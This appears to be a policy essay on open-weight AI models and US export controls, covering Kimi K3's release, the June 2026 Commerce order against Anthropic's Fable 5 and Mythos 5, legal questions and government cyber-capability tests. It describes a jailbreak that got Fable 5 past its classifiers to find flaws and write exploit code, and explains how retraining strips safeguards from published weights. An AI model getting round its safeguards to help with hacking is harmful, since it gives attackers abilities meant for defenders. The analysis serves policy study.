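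In November 2023 a bipartisan group of lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department about Chinese involvement in RISC-V (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They said that China reportedly accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, and that Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer under American sanctions, was reportedly working with the technology. They argued that the government could require Americans to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V. The department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but would have to be careful, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*.

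Senator Mark Warner was still pressing the department in September 2025, when he suggested using the deemed-export rules against American contributions to open projects that Chinese companies under US sanctions help to govern (Warner, 2025). Huawei, for example, had a seat on RISC-V International's board. He also acknowledged that open technology has been central to American innovation and that officials have historically left most of it outside the export rules.

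Mitchell's *Understanding “RISC-y Business”* gives a lawyer's reconstruction of the reasoning behind such proposals, without endorsing them. Everyone advances faster when open technology stays close to the cutting edge, but the leaders are more secure when it falls behind. On this reasoning, a government should want open technology to be nearly as good as the best private technology in calm times, but may accept slower progress to keep its lead when war seems possible. The lawmakers' position can therefore be coherent even if they fully understand the benefits of openness.

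But RISC-V is a poor target for this strategy. As CSET points out, designers of specialised AI chips typically use their own instruction sets, so restricting RISC-V would barely affect the chips that the American controls cover. Restricting it could matter more later, if ordinary processors become fast enough to exceed the thresholds. Even then, the US government couldn't stop a Swiss organisation from publishing a standard. It could only keep Americans from contributing, which would leave more of the decisions to Chinese members. Restrictions on Huawei had a similar effect in 2019, when they drove American companies out of telecommunications standards bodies, and officials later had to create an exemption.

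A restriction would also hurt American companies that use RISC-V. Dawn reported that Jack Kang of the chip start-up SiFive said it "would be like banning us from working on the internet". SiFive has a commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on it. China already has the published standard, so a restriction could at most slow future improvements, and American designers would be the first to miss out on those improvements.

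### Why the release of a model is irreversible

Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. The published file of Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so it fits on a two-terabyte drive and can be transferred in about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy works as well as the original. Chips break down or become obsolete, so a country that relies on imported chips needs a continuing supply, but it needs to download a model only once.

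Moonshot offered K3 over the internet from 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published an assessment of its hacking ability, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights during the next four days. By the evening of the release, seven providers were selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and nobody knows how many other people had downloaded the weights. In June, Anthropic had been able to disable its two most advanced models worldwide because every customer reached them through the company. Moonshot can't do the same to K3, even if the Chinese government orders it to, because others now have copies.

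Because an open-weight release cannot be undone, the developer also cannot reliably correct mistakes. If a closed model is found to give dangerous advice, its developer can change it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

The safeguards on a published model can also be removed. Developers protect closed models partly with separate programs that check requests and answers. These run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads only the weights doesn't have to use them. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training adjusts the weights, and further training can adjust them again. Retraining has many legitimate uses, and open-source software for retraining K3 was available on the day of its release, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0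 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Retraining such a large model takes more hardware than running it, which limits who can do it, but a small model needs far less. Developers can make removing the safeguards less useful by leaving dangerous material out of the original training, so that the model has less of it to reproduce.

### From hosted access to open source

A developer can choose among many degrees of release.

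| Degree of release | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access | Answers, through an app or a software interface | Who uses the model, for what and for how long |
| Hosted customisation | An adapted version that stays on the developer's servers | The same, and what customers may train it to do |
| Weights for chosen partners | The file, under a contract | The partners, through the contract, but not a leaked copy |
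| Open weights with a restrictive licence | The file, for anyone, with limits on its use | Users who obey the licence or whom a court can reach |
| Open weights with a permissive licence | The file, for almost any use | Very little |
| Open source | Weights, complete code and detailed information about the training data | Very little |
| Fully open | All of that and the training data | Very little |

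A developer gives up most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. Releasing the code and data as well mainly helps people study the model, check what went into it and build their own.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with a restrictive licence. Moonshot also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The company explained how it collected the training data but did not release the data, so outsiders can't reproduce the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out. LMSYS calls K3 "open-source", but Willison notes that Moonshot's own licensing materials use the more accurate "open weight".

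Moonshot's licence for K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Almost every cloud company that resells models is above that threshold, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Moonshot therefore keeps some power over large companies, which have contracts and reputations to protect, but the licence won't stop a spy agency or a criminal group.

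Even a fully open K3 would be hard to rebuild, because a training run of that size uses tens of thousands of chips. Publishing the recipe for a frontier model is like publishing the process for making a chip, because few people have the equipment to follow it. But a model developer can also publish the finished model, and then nobody needs to repeat the training to use it.

### How many chips does it take to run Kimi K3?

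A simple formula gives the memory that a model's weights need:

Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and most of them take up four bits each:

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

At 141 gigabytes per H200, that gives the earlier figure of ten chips.

The published file is larger because the four-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and some parts of the model use more bits. Holding 1.56 terabytes takes 12 H200s. Each conversation, which can run to a million tokens, also needs working memory on the chips.

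| Task | H200s needed |
|---|---|
| Hold 2.8 trillion parameters at exactly four bits each | 10 |
| Hold the published file | 12 |
| Run one copy in the setup given in vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) | 16 |
| Run one copy in the setup given in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* | 32 |

K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or less than 4 per cent, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. It consists largely of 896 parts, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. The chips still have to hold all the experts because the next token may need different ones. K3 therefore needs a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic it does, which suits chips like the H20.

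A medium-sized company can afford to run one copy of K3. The cloud provider Hyperstack ran it on 32 rented H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, and had it answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software. Hyperstack sells such rentals, so it has an interest in making them look easy, but it published the details of the run.

Serving a whole population is much harder. If one copy on 16 chips can answer 200 people at once, a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 copies on 80,000 chips, which together have about as much computing power as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, 757 H200s per data centre, allows 47 copies at 16 chips each, or 23 at 32. The earlier figure of 75 copies included only the memory for the weights.

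Better software can reduce the number of chips needed. On the day of K3's release, the start-up Inferact published a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead, so that K3 can check them in one pass instead of generating them one at a time. vLLM reported that this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 of Nvidia's newer chips. The gain is usually smaller on a busy server, where the chips have less spare capacity.

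Smaller models largely escape the limit. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 36 billion parameters, which would take up 18 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a good gaming graphics card. On a test of programming and other command-line tasks, the model beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model about 15 times its size. Its size still limits it at recalling facts and reasoning over long documents, where it did worse than a small closed model from OpenAI.

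Even fairly large models can run without data-centre chips. Willison (2026) expected Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, to run on two $10,000 Apple desktop computers, because people had already run earlier Kimi models of that size this way. Such a setup can serve only a few people, and slowly. Chip controls therefore do little to stop a person or small group from using a capable open model, but they can still restrict a company or government that wants to run thousands of copies.

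## Can a government lawfully restrict a model?

The US government has fairly clear legal power over the weights of a closed model, but much weaker power to stop foreigners from using that model over the internet. Under the current export rules, it has almost no power over weights that a developer has published. No court has ruled on how these rules apply to AI models. The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days.

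### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to seek or provide help with hacking (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

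Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around those safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the government, and officials spent hours on calls with Amodei and others. A senior White House official told Politico, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours" (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the administration's account alongside Anthropic's.

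On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including customers in allied countries.

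### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Sacks said this one enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so a good enough jailbreak of the public version could give anyone the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted organisations.

Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open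 letter against the order, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

These tests are good evidence that the reported technique added little danger. They don't show what a better jailbreak could have obtained from the same model, and Anthropic had a strong interest in getting the order lifted. The government has published no technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Officials may also have had another motive. One report said they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

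*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards a government could use to decide whether to restrict a model. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do something they could not already do with other tools. Under a capability standard, the government restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other tools offer the same ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk standard.

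The case for the capability standard is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The standard is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the standard could cover almost all of them. The irreversibility argument is also weaker for a hosted model than for published weights. Anthropic could block a technique or close an account at any time, though it could not recover answers users had already saved.

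### Trusted partners, then everyone

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who the users were.

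Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. If so, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, although they may have reached that view only after the order.

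A third letter, dated 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for official testing. Bove called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

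### The "is informed" letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and public rules have often followed. Kessler said the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

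The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some basis in fact. But the order applied to every foreign person, so even a nurse in Canada needed a licence, and the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule that broadly.

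A rule based on nationality keeps out millions of harmless users and still misses some of the people it is meant to stop. Any foreign customer might be a front for a spy agency, as Commerce could argue, but a spy agency can also work through an American.

The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that they said the act required. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether other models had the same ability and who would decide when to restore access. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not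 require one.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose two Canadian engineers, one in Toronto and the other in Boston on a work visa, ask Fable 5 to correct a program. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what each engineer receives.

For the engineer in Toronto, the ordinary definition of an export applies, which is sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States. Anthropic sends corrected code across the border, but the model stays on its servers.

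The deemed-export rule covers the engineer in Boston. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country legally exports it to that person's home country. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item may not count, and merely having potential access to it does not. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating the answer to a prompt as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

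The BIS opinions that had left chip rental unrestricted support that conclusion. Under those opinions, using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The bureau still had them on its website when it wrote to Anthropic.

The same model can raise quite different legal questions depending on what its developer provides:

| What happens | What the foreign person receives | Likely position under the export rules |
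|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends a copy of the weights to London | The model | An export, which needs a licence if the weights are controlled |
| A foreign employee in California works directly with the weights | The model | Probably a deemed export, if the weights are controlled |
| A customer in Toronto gets an answer to a prompt | The answer | Probably not an export of the model |
| The answer contains controlled technical information | That information | Possibly an export of the information |
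| A developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | The model | Outside the rules once published |

The Commerce Department's best reply is that enough access to a model amounts to a release if a rival can obtain part of the model's ability from its answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of it.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which is very hard to read. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If handing over object code isn't a deemed export even though someone could laboriously copy the software from it, it is hard to see why letting someone prompt a model should be one just because they could distil it.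 The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary customer who asks a few questions and less so for an organised campaign that asks millions, but the order did not distinguish between the two.

Rozenshtein suggests instead that the model's answers could be controlled. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use certain items, so an answer that explained how to build controlled hacking software might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But it would justify blocking only particular kinds of answers, whereas the letter required a licence for the whole model without naming any controlled item that its answers might help to build.

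Congress may settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency already claims.

The critics have the better argument about ordinary users, based on the text of the rules. Commerce has a much stronger case about foreign employees who work with the weights, but enforcing the rules against them would make jailbreaks harder to fix, because some of them are the researchers who do that work.

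BIS has not openly extended its June theory to the rest of the industry. In November, it restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies by controlling the hardware going into data centres, as Morrison Foerster describes, instead of declaring all remote use an export.

### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software around Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Such a case is hard to win because the act exempts export control decisions from the law that courts ordinarily use to review federal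 agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce therefore withdrew its order without a court ruling against the order, and it could send a similar letter at any time.

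Anthropic and the government are in court over a separate dispute. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). But in another case a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and the company has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither case decides whether a prompt is an export, but the dispute explains why some people suspected that the June order was a punishment, especially as the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies.

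### Why published weights are outside the rules

Export rules generally do not apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified software counts as published once its owner makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then no longer has jurisdiction over it.

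The exemption exists partly because a licence requirement achieves little when a foreign buyer can download the same file from a public site. It also protects scientists and programmers who want to share their work, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution may require that protection anyway.

According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption because so many people used Fable 5. That seems doubtful, since users could not download the model. The exemption fits open-weight models much better. An American developer that posts its weights for anyone to copy takes them outside the export rules, at least if the licence lets people pass them on.

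BIS wrote this exemption and can narrow it. It already has special rules for some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled certain files that let a 3D printer make a gun, even when their owners post them online. Weights resemble the gun files in that a machine can use them directly, so BIS could add dangerous weights to the exceptions. The control would do little good, however, unless BIS acted before the weights were published.

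### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The government's first attempt to control models was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about eight times as many as in the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies.

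BIS listed model weights as technology, not software. The deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code, so if weights counted as object code, showing them to a foreign engineer in California would not be a deemed export.

The rule left out open-weight models. BIS judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since a rival could download something better. Under this incremental-risk standard, the control would have narrowed as open-weight models improved.

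BIS never enforced the rule, which the Trump administration said would have "stifled American innovation". The rule was still formally in the regulations in June 2026, though Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review describe it as rescinded. Commerce might therefore have tried to revive its entry for weights. That would have helped control copies of the model and the employees who handled them, but not customers' prompts. The administration had rejected the rule as too burdensome, but it later imposed a broader restriction on two models by private letter.

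### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing, but whether it protects model weights is unsettled. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so anyone who wanted to post it online needed an export licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The government said he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The court later withdrew that opinion to hear the case again with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before those judges ruled. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another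 appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The government did win a case in 1996. Philip Karn had wanted to export a textbook on encryption and a disk containing the programs printed in it. Officials let him export the book without a licence but required one for the disk. A federal court upheld this, reasoning that the government was restricting what the disk could do rather than the ideas it expressed.

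Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program was. People write source code for other people to read as well as for computers, but nobody writes weights by hand or can read a few trillion numbers and learn what the developer wanted to express. But a developer does choose what its model will and won't write about. Researchers also study weights and publish what they learn, so a court might treat publishing weights as scientific communication even if no one reads the file directly.

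Even if publishing model weights is protected speech, some restrictions could still be lawful. Courts allow the government to regulate the practical effects of expressive conduct if the rule serves an important interest, is unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. A narrow rule against publishing weights that could help someone make a biological weapon might pass that test. A ban on all large open-weight models would probably be harder to defend.

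A licence requirement raises another problem because it stops publication before anyone has shown harm. The Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, that a licensing body must decide quickly, go promptly to court if it refuses, and bear the burden of proof there. The letter to Anthropic included none of these safeguards. It set no deadline for a decision and did not explain what Anthropic had to fix. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the government could easily provide deadlines and reasons, and they would make the system fairer even if a court later decided that weights are not speech.

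### Banning Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, news reports said US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Export controls can't impose such a ban because the models come from abroad, so the government would have to restrict what Americans import, host or use.

One possible basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. A 2019 executive order already uses it against risky foreign communications technology. But Congress amended the act to bar presidents from using it to block "informational materials". In 2020, federal courts relied partly on that limit when they halted President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether a file of model weights counts as informational material is another open question.

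Moonshot, a company based in China, could not easily claim First Amendment rights, but its American users could. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, and struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda sent to them from abroad. In 2025, however, the court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, because Congress wanted to keep the Chinese government from getting Americans' data. That reasoning applies poorly to open weights, because a company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers sends no data to China.

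A new law would be easier to defend in court than an emergency order if it addressed a particular danger, such as hidden instructions in a model used to run power stations. A law like that would also be the easiest to enforce. The government can tell its agencies, its contractors and large cloud companies not to use a model, but it can do little to stop people who have already downloaded the file from using it. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) still treated a ban as hypothetical and asked whether anyone could implement one.

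### Voluntary review, licences and safe harbours

For American models, the government has so far relied on a review it calls voluntary. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a system in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. On 26 June another AI developer said it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. It called this a "short-term step".

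The word "voluntary" is somewhat misleading after the Anthropic order. Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers don't follow the process, and that companies now know this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. As of October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could share them with other governments.

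*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the review. Open-weight models would seem to need review more than hosted ones, because a developer can correct a hosted model after release but can't recall published weights. The exemption makes more sense under an incremental-risk standard, since the best American open-weight models are weaker than both the best closed models and the best Chinese open-weight models. It would be hard to justify if an American company published the weights of a model as strong as Mythos 5.

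A formal licensing system would replace private letters with a public rule. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed such a system, writing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that independent testing found too dangerous. His proposal included protection against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing temporary category on its control list to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence. But licensing would cause delays, which would hurt small developers more than companies with their own export lawyers.

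A safe harbour would leave release legal without a licence and protect developers who met published conditions. For example, a company that tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and serious cyber attacks, and gave the results to the government 30 days before release, could be exempt from later penalties for publishing it. This would suit open-weight developers, who need to know their legal risk before they release weights they can't recall. It would also protect a company whose model passed every test and later proved dangerous.

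Both approaches need an agreed measure of danger. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would score low on added ability. The scores would be of little use for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and don't need a jailbreak. A licence or safe harbour for those models would have to depend on what they can do without safeguards.

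## What are the risks and benefits of releasing powerful models openly?

To decide which open-weight models to restrict, if any, a government has to estimate how much harm each release would do. A useful measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what attackers could do without it:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A model that explains how to pick locks adds almost no risk if library books already explain it. Defenders can also use a released model to prevent attacks. If a release helps them more than it helps attackers, its marginal risk is negative.

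The estimated added risk of releasing a model openly depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Suppose the best open-weight model can carry out 30 per cent of some set of attacks, a new one can carry out 40 per cent, and a closed model can carry out 70 per cent but refuses most harmful requests. The new model adds ten points compared with the older open-weight model. It seems to add nothing compared with the closed model, but that is misleading if attackers can't get the closed model to help them. Small additions also accumulate. Five releases that each add ten points would take attackers from 30 per cent to 80, and a government that compared each model only with the one before might approve all five.

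### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models also get credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading and writing its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack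 ability, study shows*.

The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where attackers can run any program on the target. K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, so its 32 per cent comes entirely from partial progress. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

The other test was the 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network mentioned earlier. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The network has about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. Ten attempts is a small sample, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45 per cent. The average step reached is better evidence of a gap. It was 17 for K3, 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

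The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it understates how useful K3 would be to a criminal compared with the closed models, which normally run with their safeguards on. Those safeguards can fail, as the GTG-1002 hackers showed in 2025, but Anthropic could at least close the hackers' accounts.

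In other respects the network test was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, no one was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no penalty. The designers had also made sure that there was a way to complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had let it in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found much the same in a separate test. Unlike GLM-5.2, K3 could sustain a long attack through repeated setbacks, but it had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems.

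### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

The risk from open-weight models also depends on how soon they catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. On longer simulated intrusions it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

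Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines hacking tests into one index and finds GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Lyptus Research estimates a lag of 5.7 months based on 291 tasks, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been only about four months behind in general ability since January 2026. Hacking therefore appears to be one of their weaker areas.

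Lyptus Research also found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, which implies that they can handle tasks about half as long.

The newest evidence comes from Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of them in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models have. K3.1 Pro refused none of the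 tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

In June, the Commerce Department restricted two models, including Mythos 5. About five months later, anyone could download a model that hacked these networks as well as Mythos 5 did. Even if Commerce had kept the order in force, it would have kept this ability from the public for a few months at most. That delay could still be valuable, because defenders can use the best closed models to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

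The value of a lag of about five months depends on the target. A browser maker can repair a flaw and update most users within weeks, while a hospital may run the same scanner software for years.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In late July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's letter defending openness, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic published a reply from Dario Amodei within days. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or spies, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

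| Point | Industry letter | Amodei | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and cost | Users need not train a model or pay top prices for every task | Agrees | Tests show lower prices; the wider gains are an assumption |
| Competition | More rivalry in models, chips, cloud services and applications | Agrees, at least for some uses | Many companies can sell the same model; neither side measures the effect |
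| Customer control | Customers avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees | The shutdown of June 2026 |
| Single points of failure | A few closed models concentrate the danger | Does not answer directly | The shutdown of June 2026 |
| Safeguards | Outside researchers can find flaws and improve protection | Doubts that openness necessarily helps | Some research needs the weights; users can remove safeguards |
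| Defence against hackers | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Attackers may gain more | A real case of help to defenders; no overall measure |
| Biology | Not mentioned | Attackers may have a large advantage | An argument from experience with vaccines, not a test |

Both sides have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, Meta and Mistral publish such models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Investors who signed the letter, such as Andreessen Horowitz, back start-ups that would otherwise pay for closed models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the chip controls and limits on distillation that Amodei wants would hold back its Chinese competitors. Statements that go against a company's interest therefore deserve more weight, such as Amodei's opposition to a ban and the letter's statement that modified models "are difficult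 to trace or reverse".

### Cost and competition
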